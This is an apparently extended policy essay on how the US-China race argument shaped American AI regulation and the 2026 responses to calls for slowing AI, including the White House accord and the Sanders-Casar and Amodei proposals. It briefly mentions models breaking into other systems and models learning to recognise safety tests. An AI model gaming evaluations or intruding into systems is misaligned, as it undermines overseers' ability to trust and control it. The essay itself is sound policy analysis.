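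*US-China AI Race* (2023), from the AI Now Institute, a critic of big technology companies, describes how industry and national security figures used the race with China to resist regulation, while the government gave large-scale AI more support. The institute counts the race among the main arguments used against a federal data protection law and a package of antitrust reforms. Congress passed neither. But members also disagreed about whether a federal privacy law should override state laws and let people sue companies, so the privacy bill might well have failed even if nobody had mentioned China.

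In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress had created, gave the argument official backing. Its chairman was Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. The commission wanted more federal money for research, five times as much Pentagon spending on AI and tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. The Pentagon's budget request for AI more than doubled, from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, but remained well short of the fivefold increase the commission wanted.

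The commission had more success with chips. Several people behind the October 2022 chip controls had worked together at a Georgetown University research centre or in the White House science office, and one of them, Jason Matheny, had also served on the commission. The controls are probably the clearest case of the race changing a decision, because they went against the interests of American chip companies. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) notes that a later rule on a single chip, the H20, cost Nvidia billions of dollars in unsold stock.

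*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Axios reporters on their background conversations with President Biden's top officials. The reporters recalled that the officials also worried about jobs and misinformation, but in every conversation came back to keeping China "from beating us to the AI punch".

These officials thought the United States could race China and still regulate AI at home. In October 2023 Biden ordered AI companies to report basic safety information to the government. Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* describes his administration as seeing a race that America could lead, though not necessarily win. The administration tried to stay ahead mainly by slowing China down.

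### The answer to the 2023 pause letter

Mike Rounds, a Republican who led the Senate's AI caucus, rejected the Future of Life Institute's letter calling for a six-month pause almost as soon as it became news. He feared that China would carry on while America held back, unless China was "prepared to show evidence that they're going to do the same thing", according to Fox News' *Elon Musk, tech leaders call for major halt to AI systems*. MeriTalk reported that on 30 March General Paul Nakasone, the head of US Cyber Command, also warned a House subcommittee against a pause.

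Rounds raised the letter again on 19 April, at a hearing of the Senate Armed Services Committee's cybersecurity panel. He asked whether America's rivals would pause too. "The greater risk is taking a pause while our competitors leap ahead of us," he said, according to TechTarget. The witnesses were Matheny, by then the head of RAND, and executives from Palantir and Shift5, which both sell technology to the armed forces. All three told him a pause would be neither practical nor wise for the military, Defense Daily reported.

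Matheny's main objection, that "it's unclear how we would use that pause," had little to do with speed. Amodei later wrote something close to this about 2023. Matheny feared cyber and biological weapons that nobody could defend against. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Matheny (2023) thought that the models behind such weapons would most likely be stolen from the United States or built with American chips. That is a good reason to guard models and control chips, but not to build stronger models faster, since each new model could also be stolen.

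Rounds's condition was also close to the letter's demand for a verifiable pause by all key actors. The hearing could have covered what evidence from China would satisfy him and how to get it, but the witnesses' doubts about an international agreement seem to have ended the discussion.

Fear of China probably didn't defeat the pause by itself. No laboratory stopped training, but the laboratories were competing with one another for customers, and no law required them to stop. Rounds didn't oppose all regulation. Akin Gump's *Senate Armed Services Committee Holds Hearings on AI* (2023) records that he and the panel's chairman, Joe Manchin, asked the witnesses to suggest rules for cybersecurity and for the military's use of AI.

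China was cited as a reason to avoid rules because it might race ahead without them, but witnesses at other Senate hearings that year and the next also argued against rules because China had so many. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) quotes Rijul Gupta, the head of the company DeepMedia AI, who agreed that something had to be done but warned the senators not to copy Chinese regulations.

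Some people already thought the United States did not have to choose between regulating AI and leading in it. *Regulate or Compete?*, an essay in a newsletter on AI risk, argued that America's lead was large enough, and the dangers serious enough, to justify guardrails even if they slowed innovation.

### Racing as a reason to deregulate

Trump had promised during his 2024 campaign to repeal Biden's order on his first day back in office, as Responsible Statecraft noted at the time. He repealed it on 20 January 2025, the day DeepSeek released its R1 model. David Sacks, then his AI adviser, said that R1 proved Trump right, because Biden's order had hampered American companies "without asking whether China would do the same". R1 can't have caused the repeal, since Trump had promised it months earlier. The Republican platform had given other reasons for it, saying that the order held back innovation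 and imposed left-wing ideas.

Vice President Vance applied the argument to a pause, saying that if America stopped to work on safety, it might find itself "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I.", meaning AI controlled by the People's Republic of China. Like Rounds, he was talking about a pause that China didn't join. No bill to pause AI was before Congress, but his remark showed the objection a president who proposed a pause would have to answer.

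The administration asked companies for advice before it wrote its AI policy, and several brought up the race. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes OpenAI's warning that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030". Anthropic and Google also referred to Chinese or global competition. The resulting AI Action Plan of July 2025 was titled "Winning the Race", and its opening line referred to "a race to achieve global dominance". Its proposals included removing regulations, speeding up data centre construction, discouraging state AI laws and using AI in government, especially in the military.

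More data centres might help America compete, but the plan also told officials to delete references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from a federal guide to AI risks. Those deletions would hardly help an American company build a better model than a Chinese one, so the administration probably used the race to justify a change it wanted for other reasons.

The plan contains little about China itself. NIPP, a hawkish defence think tank, counts two mentions and complains that neither concerns Beijing's political aims. The administration often used "winning" to mean selling American technology. Sacks defined victory as a world that runs on American chips and software, and some of his colleagues doubted that AGI was close enough to be worth racing for.

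This was almost the reverse of Biden's policy. Selling chips to China helps a rival if the race is for AGI, but if the race is for customers, refusing to sell means losing them. Phenomenal World (2025) attributes the change partly to American technology companies that could make little more money from restrictions and wanted foreign markets. Rendall and colleagues see the repeated loosening of chip controls, including the H200 decision, as a sign that Washington has not consistently acted as if it were in a race at all.

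Early in 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the armed forces to integrate AI into a range of systems. Arbel and Tokson quote his explanation that "speed wins", and that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment". Hegseth accepted that speed and safety might conflict and chose speed, whereas most people who invoke the race with China say that America can have both.

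### Why the argument failed over state laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The head of a technology trade group called this moratorium "important in the race against China", and advertisements warned against letting China "get the upper hand". Senator Ted Cruz, its main supporter in the Senate, wanted America to "outrace" China in innovation instead of adopting European-style regulation.

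On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to take the moratorium out of the bill. Cruz also voted to remove it once it was clearly going to lose, so the senators were less united than the count suggests. But there was real opposition, much of it from Republicans. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee had negotiated a compromise with Cruz, then abandoned it because she thought it would leave children and musicians unprotected. Republican governors objected to losing power to Washington.

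Supporters tried that autumn to attach a similar measure to the annual defence bill, but failed again. In December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states with the loss of federal broadband money. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, though. California had enacted SB 53 in September, and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act later in December.

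The moratorium best shows the limits of the argument. It covered laws on deepfakes, children's safety and discrimination, which voters care about and which have little to do with whether China builds a stronger model first. It also needed the votes of senators who answer to those voters, whereas the chip controls and the repeal of Biden's order needed only a president and a few officials. Fear of China may therefore be more persuasive in the executive branch than in Congress, at least when a policy would visibly take something away from Americans.

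By the spring of 2026, opponents of regulation were also using China to discredit their critics. When Senator Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese scholars to a panel on the dangers of AI, allies of the industry attacked him for it. *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash* (Capelouto, 2026) reports a related theory that Chinese propaganda was behind Americans' objections to data centres. The head of the American Edge Project, a lobbying group that Meta funds, wrote that Beijing "is trying to talk us into handcuffing ourselves". Samm Sacks, who studies Chinese technology policy, thought Chinese state media were more likely exploiting an argument Americans were already having.

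### What the companies contributed

Liu's article summarises her research with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Shakeel Hashim and Coleman Snell, which Rendall and colleagues cite in its finished form as *When the Chips Are Down*. The four researchers argue that technology companies promoted the idea of a race to get the policies they wanted. Some of their examples follow, along with what happened afterwards.

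| Who brought up China | What they wanted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman of OpenAI, 2017 | Billions in government money, to match a supposed Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" | One official concluded that it was a "sales pitch" |
| Palantir and Scale AI | More Pentagon spending on AI | The budget grew, and both won large defence contracts |
| A website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, 2024 | Defeat of SB 1047, a California bill requiring safety tests | The governor vetoed it, mainly because it covered only the largest models |
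| OpenAI, 2025 | Faster data centre construction, more government use of AI and looser copyright rules | The AI Action Plan backed the first two |
| Nvidia, 2025 | Fewer limits on chip exports | The government banned the H20 in April but later allowed sales of the better H200 |

This is good evidence that companies found China a useful argument. OpenAI's 2025 submission mentioned China more than 30 times and used it to support every proposal. The evidence that the argument worked is weaker. Altman's early attempt seems to have failed, the California governor gave a different reason for his veto, and the government first rejected Nvidia's position and then partly accepted it. Defence spending might have risen anyway, since generals knew about China independently of Palantir.

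Marc Andreessen, a founder of Andreessen Horowitz, has given more direct evidence. He has said that policymakers who favour regulating AI change their minds when he mentions China and start saying that America has to beat the Chinese, though a lobbyist has reason to exaggerate his own influence. Hashim told Responsible Statecraft that experienced lobbyists keep talking about China "because it works", which is a reasonable guess, but lobbyists also repeat arguments that simply don't hurt their case.

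The companies also wanted different policies. Anthropic cited the race to argue for strict chip controls and Nvidia to argue for loose ones. And some of the people who talked most about a race had doubts about pursuing it at full speed. Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, which warned in March 2025 that a bid to dominate the world with AI would invite sabotage. Less than two months earlier, Wang had bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that America "must win the AI war".

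Government officials may have needed little persuading. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, a review of earlier research, finds that the framing comes largely from officials and policy commentators who see AI as vital to national security. Liu also accepts that some advocates sincerely believe in the race. She discloses that Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, also paid for work at two of the research organisations that she says influenced Biden's chip policy. This connection doesn't undermine her evidence, but it shows how few people in this debate are independent of the groups involved.

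### Officials who think the threat is real

Officials who talk about a race would say the companies' motives are irrelevant. An argument can serve Palantir's interests and still be true. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, in a clip played on a Brookings podcast, said China was second in AI and "trailing substantially", and that America wanted to keep its lead. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum said the country "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race". NIPP argues that Washington has underestimated Beijing since the Cold War, when it assumed trade would make China more liberal.

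Those who cite the race with China as an argument against restraint have some strong evidence. China's government announced in 2017 that it wanted to lead the world in AI, before most American politicians had given the subject much thought. Kyle Chan, who doubts that Beijing is pursuing AGI, still told Congress that China is "running several different AI races" and that the United States should respond with export controls, data centres and support for open models.

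When Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the race a fiction, he is disputing only the claim that China's government is trying to reach superintelligence first and use it to dominate the world. In his view, the companies racing to AGI are mostly American and are racing one another. Liu adds that AI+, China's main programme for spreading AI through its economy, does not mention AGI, and that Beijing has not tried to gather the country's chips into one project. It would probably have to do so to compete for superintelligence.

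Both sides can therefore be right, since China can be a serious rival in industry and weapons without racing to superintelligence. But Rounds and Vance needed the narrower claim that China is racing to superintelligence, or a similar one, to show that a pause would be dangerous. The evidence for that claim is much weaker than the evidence for a general rivalry.

Acting on the narrower claim could also help make it true. Samm Sacks was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the Action Plan came out. One Chinese participant told the group that the plan's opening line about global dominance had made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety rules.

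## How has Washington answered the calls to slow down?

American technology companies had warned Washington for years that regulation would help China. In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of the leading AI companies asked the government to help develop ways to slow AI down. The Trump administration has since backed outside audits and opened talks with China, but it has refused to limit the speed of development. By the end of November, when Amodei published his principles for a law, Congress had not set a limit either.

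### The employees' letter

The employees published *Pacing the Frontier* on 28 July, about a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. *Pacing the Frontier* had 1,134 signatures at launch (Stan, 2026), and Mowshowitz counted 1,224 by the next day. The signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer and Amodei.

The signatories wrote that companies and countries are under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that nobody yet has the means to slow everyone at once. *Pacing the Frontier* therefore asks only for help developing those means, not for an immediate slowdown. CNN nevertheless began its report, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026), by saying that the signatories had urged the government to slow the pace of development.

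Researching how to verify a slowdown would not reduce America's lead in AI, so an official could support that research and still oppose slowing down. An official who expects China to cheat has a particularly good reason to want better ways to detect cheating.

OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the idea. OpenAI told CNN it hoped to contribute to work led by the American government, and Anthropic welcomed the broad agreement on tools for pacing development, "including the ability to slow it". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the same day that companies might have to pace development to give society time to prepare. Meta declined to comment and Google did not immediately respond, although senior people at both had signed. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works at Thinking Machines, wanted the labs to start designing the tools without waiting for the government.

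The administration was already becoming less hands-off. Banks had warned Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that advanced models could threaten critical infrastructure, including the Federal Reserve systems that banks use to send one another money. *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent's AI worries* (Mueller, 2026) reports that Bessent then helped shape an executive order, which Trump signed in June. The order created a voluntary process for companies to share their models with the government before release. Bessent said that month that he was looking for a balance between innovation and safety that would "maintain our lead" over China.

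The government had also restricted the release of models from Anthropic and OpenAI. So by the time Amodei called for pacing in September, the administration had accepted delaying releases, but slowing research was a much bigger step.

### Trump, Bessent and Johnson respond

Trump left open the possibility of safety measures when he answered Amodei. "We can put guardrails. We can do this and that," he told CBS News, according to TheWrap's *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*. But he thought "negative forces" were warning about things that wouldn't happen.

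He gave more reasons on his platform, Truth Social. Business Today's *'Don't kill the Golden Goose'* quotes his claim that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies. In his view, the only other guardrail needed was a strong president. He blamed the opposition to AI and data centres on a "SICK conspiracy" that pleased only China, and said it existed only because America was ahead of every other country "by a lot".

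Trump's claim that America has a large lead weakens his case against a slowdown, because a country that far ahead could lose a few months and still be in front. He could answer that America is ahead because it hasn't slowed down, but even if so, giving up part of a large lead wouldn't necessarily put it behind. His point about existing powers is stronger, since the government had already forced Anthropic to withdraw models. But those models were finished products, and Amodei worries that companies may build something dangerous before they have a product to withdraw.

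Trump went further at the United Nations on 22 September, saying "We will only encourage superintelligence," according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* (2026). He seems to have meant AI in general. He had ordered officials to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" because he thought "artificial" made the technology sound fake. The remark is weak evidence that he wants machines far more intelligent than people, but it does show that he did not intend to slow AI down.

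Bessent had said on 8 September that America couldn't pause because China wouldn't. A week later, three days after Amodei's essay came out, he made a different argument to the House Financial Services Committee, that companies should pay for any harm they cause. "The best way to guarantee safety is that the creators are liable," he said, according to FedScoop's *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*. He accused the laboratories of offering to slow down in return for a liability waiver.

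Bessent's complaint misrepresents Amodei, who had asked for a narrow waiver so that companies could discuss safety with one another without breaking antitrust law. The complaint fits OpenAI better, because OpenAI had backed an Illinois bill to limit liability for harm from AI. In November Amodei wrote that complying with a new safety law should not protect a company that had failed to take reasonable care.

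Liability is useful in a race because it gives companies a reason to be careful without making the government decide how fast AI should advance. But it works best when a company can pay for the damage. A company as valuable as OpenAI might be able to cover the damage that Amodei fears from a botnet, but no company could compensate people for a disaster that killed most of them. The threat of a lawsuit would also do little to deter a company that expected to be first to superintelligence.

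Bessent also feared that big laboratories would use regulation to keep out competitors. He wanted more American open-source AI to compete with China. *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China* (Revell, 2026) reports that he told the committee Chinese companies were distilling America's closed models. American open models might help the US in the contest over adoption by winning customers from Chinese ones. But anyone, including a Chinese laboratory, can download an open model, and its developer can't withdraw it later. Bessent's proposal would therefore make release delays harder to use.

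By early October Bessent was more conciliatory. International Business Times' *Treasury Secretary Bessent Seeks To Calm AI Concerns* (2026) reports that he criticised "alarmism" about AI but wanted safe development and more cooperation with China.

Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, answered Amodei on television on 13 September. He told CNN that Congress could not impose a moratorium "because China will overlap us". He also said the companies disagreed about what the guardrails should be and that Congress knew less about AI than they did. *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead* (Phifer, 2026) reports that Johnson would have preferred a meeting between Trump, members of Congress and the heads of the companies. He told NBC he would call the House back for a vote "if we had a solution".

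But Johnson was happy for companies to slow down voluntarily, and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had said much the same the night before. Their position is hard to reconcile with their worry about China, because a slowdown shrinks America's lead by the same amount whether companies choose it or a law requires it. A voluntary slowdown is easier to reverse, which is some reassurance to people worried about China. It is also easier for one company to abandon, and antitrust law makes it risky for rivals to agree to one.

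Johnson's claim that the companies had no agreed plan was better supported. Amodei's September essay proposed a direction for policy, but Congress couldn't have voted on it as it stood. CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* reports that House Democrats still wanted Johnson to delay the coming recess until Congress had passed AI safeguards. Their leader, Hakeem Jeffries, called for "decisive action now so that we can slow down". A bipartisan group of ten House members also asked the leadership to speed up existing bills on AI oversight.

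### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. ABP Live's *Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence’ AI Accord* describes a one-page agreement with four layers of control:

1. Each company monitors its models during training and use, looking at cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and whether they break into other systems.
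2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator from outside the company makes its own assessment.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also promised to meet regularly to agree on standards. Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing".

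Two weeks after saying that the only extra guardrail AI needed was a strong president, Trump signed a document that calls outside assessments "critical to ensuring a safe future for everyone". The White House presented this as part of America's success, saying in an accompanying statement that America was "once again pushing the technological frontier forward" (quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*). The administration could support audits without appearing to give in to calls for a slowdown, because none of the four layers requires a company to slow down.

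The outside audits are probably the most useful part of the accord, but the companies kept a lot of control over them. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord doesn't set up a common auditor or specify how to test the safeguards. One company could hire a demanding auditor and another a lenient one, and both would keep their promise. The auditors also report to the company's own board, whereas Amodei wants his embedded evaluators to be able to publish findings without the company editing them. He still welcomed the accord for advocating similar steps.

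The accord could still help with pacing later. If companies ever agree to limits, they will need outsiders who already understand their systems and can check compliance. The signatories also wrote that it may eventually make sense to turn the steps into law.

On the day of the signing, Trump formally ordered the government to use "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" where the law allowed, and asked for a federal definition within 60 days. If the government calls every chatbot "super intelligence", people could mistake a proposal to ban superintelligence for a proposal to ban all AI.

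Trump also planned an "AI Force" and a new official to lead federal policy, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. By October he was calling it the Super Intelligence Force, and Gizmodo reported that he had chosen Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead it. Such an appointment can help agencies work together, but Congress would probably have to pass a law before the force could limit how fast private companies develop AI.

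### The ban that Sanders and Casar want

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, the chair of the Congressional Progressive Caucus, presented a much stricter plan on 23 September. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would permanently prohibit superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal Department of Artificial Intelligence was running and had set safety rules. Companies would then need the department's approval to deploy advanced systems.

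People who broke the law could spend up to 20 years in prison, and the government could force a company to dissolve, which the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". A few employees of AI companies support the bill. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who said that superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that "we shouldn't be playing such games".

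Sanders and Casar answer the objection about China in their press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. They say America would pursue international agreements, work with allies and use export controls to stop anyone from building superintelligence. Export controls are usually meant to help America win the race, but here they would help enforce a ban.

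The weakness is the timing, because America would pause at once, before any other country had agreed to. The pause would last until the new department was working and had written its rules, which could take a long time. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau took a year to open after Congress created it in 2010. AI Futures Project thinks China would need about a year to catch up if America stopped completely, so America could lose its whole lead before the department approved its first model. Someone who expects superintelligence to kill everyone might accept that risk, but the sponsors could reduce it by setting a deadline for the rules or letting the department open in stages.

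The bill's reach also depends on how its final text defines superintelligence. The press release describes AI that exceeds human performance in most domains, or that could destroy or disempower humanity. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* cites a broader definition from a summary of the bill, covering systems that match human performance across a broad range of tasks or that someone could easily modify to do so. Shengjia Zhao, Meta AI's chief scientist, wrote in July that the leading laboratories were very close to AI that could exceed even the best people on almost every measure of intelligence. If he is right, the bill's permanent ban on superintelligence could soon cover new frontier models under the broader definition.

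### Amodei's speed limit

Amodei's November essay offers Congress an outline for a law that would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. It has five parts:

1. Companies would assess the risks when they start training a frontier model or using it internally, as well as before release, and would report serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models, and regulators could block the training, internal use or release of one that posed an unacceptable risk.
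3. Every frontier company would admit embedded evaluators.
4. A company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successors.
5. Regulators would block models that crossed certain thresholds of capability without matching improvements in safety.

The fourth part is the speed limit, a 90-day wait before a company's capabilities researchers could use its new model. During the wait, the company could still use the model for safety work, and a qualified agency could extend the period, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. If a company finished a much better model every six months, the wait would keep its capabilities researchers on the older model for half of that time. If AI sped up research so much that a new model arrived every three months, they would always be using the previous model. The rule would therefore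 have the most effect if recursive self-improvement accelerated.

A wait of this length also avoids the problem with AI Futures Project's nine-month rule. Because the wait is shorter than America's lead, American researchers would still have better models to work with than their Chinese rivals. But Lifland estimates that the rule would gain only about two months.

The fifth part is Amodei's alternative to a cap on compute. Unlike a cap, which limits careful and careless companies equally, a threshold would let a company continue if its safety work had kept up. America might then lose very little of its lead. But Amodei hasn't proposed any values for the thresholds, so no one can say how many months America would lose. The thresholds would also depend on tests that models may learn to recognise.

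Mowshowitz supports the principles but doubts they would force a reluctant company to change much. He thinks a company could write a risk report that satisfied the law without revealing what it really believed. He says Anthropic has already written one safety framework to comply with California's SB 53 and kept a separate policy that it takes more seriously.

To deal with China, Amodei would combine the law with tighter chip controls and limits on Chinese access to foreign data centres, and he backs three bills on chips. Members of Congress who worry about China could easily vote for the chip bills and ignore the speed limit. America's lead would then grow, but no company would have to use it for safety.

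### What states could still do

Amodei wants a federal law to set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas. Anthropic said in June that Congress should override state AI laws only with a federal law at least as strong as the company's own proposal. Even then, states would keep their power over matters such as child safety.

Mowshowitz would divide the work almost the other way round. He is willing to let Congress override state laws on deepfakes, content labels and child safety, but thinks states must be free to regulate frontier models. He would let a federal law on those models override state laws only on the specific points it covers. Companies would answer that they can't easily train one model under several sets of rules. OpenAI had called for mandatory national rules in September, Reuters reported.

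US states can't negotiate with China or control chip exports, so their laws can't protect America's lead in the way Amodei and Sanders promise. But California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act mostly concern testing and disclosure, so they do little to reduce that lead.

| Proposal | Effect on the speed of AI development | How it deals with China | Where it stood by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
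| White House accord | No limit | Presents American leadership and safety as one project | Signed, but voluntary |
| Sanders and Casar's bill | Immediate pause, then federal approval; permanent ban on superintelligence | Seeks agreements and uses export controls, but America pauses first | Casar still promoting it |
| Amodei's principles | A 60 to 90 day wait and safety thresholds | Tighter controls on chips and rented compute | An outline, not a bill |
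| California and New York laws | No direct limit | Leave it to the federal government | Passed in 2025 |

### Each side in the other's words

By the autumn, supporters and opponents of a slowdown were both talking about safety and about staying ahead. Amodei wrote in September that a slowdown must not let China overtake America and its allies, according to The Indian Express. Christian Ryan, an Anthropic employee who signed the July letter, called an American-backed effort to develop tools for pacing vital to "the liberties of the free world".

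Johnson said Congress had to put up guardrails and protect America's edge over China at the same time. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said the accord should give people more confidence that AI would work as intended. Bessent presented liability, which requires no slowdown, as the best guarantee of safety.

Nearly everyone now agrees that companies should test their models and that America should stay ahead of China. But this agreement obscures the main dispute, which is what to do when the two aims conflict. Johnson opposes a moratorium because it might cost America its lead. Amodei would give up some of the lead for safety, but not all of it. Sanders rejects even that compromise. In the press release that Orlando Advocate reprinted, he compares AI development to speeding towards a cliff, where slowing down a little isn't enough and "you hit the brakes."

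Politicians who support pacing as a way to keep the US lead would also have a reason to abandon it if a Chinese model topped the rankings during a slowdown, even if the danger had grown. Sanders's argument doesn't depend on the rankings, but it is much less persuasive to anyone who thinks China won't slow down.

### The next Congress

Rodriguez reported that two thirds of Americans think AI is moving too fast, which gives supporters of a slowdown some encouragement. But we can't infer from this how many would still want to slow down if it meant that China might catch up, which is the choice Trump and Johnson put to the public.

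The ban had little chance in the Republican Congress of 2026. Democrats take control in January 2027, according to the Bulgarian news site Actualno, and Casar had wanted them to make the bill a priority if they won. Casar was still pressing for it on 30 November, after Amodei's second essay, writing "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better," according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Democrats looking to the 2028 presidential election have also been publishing their own plans. Wes Moore, the governor of Maryland, announced his the day before Sanders and Casar presented their bill.

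A Democratic majority still couldn't slow AI down by itself. Trump can veto any bill, and Congress needs two thirds of both chambers to override him, so a law would need many Republican votes unless Trump changed his mind. The Straits Times judged in September that major safety legislation was unlikely before a serious incident. A law that made the accord's audits compulsory would probably be easier to pass, because Trump has already signed a document that allows for it. That law would show regulators more of what companies are doing, but it wouldn't make any company slow down.
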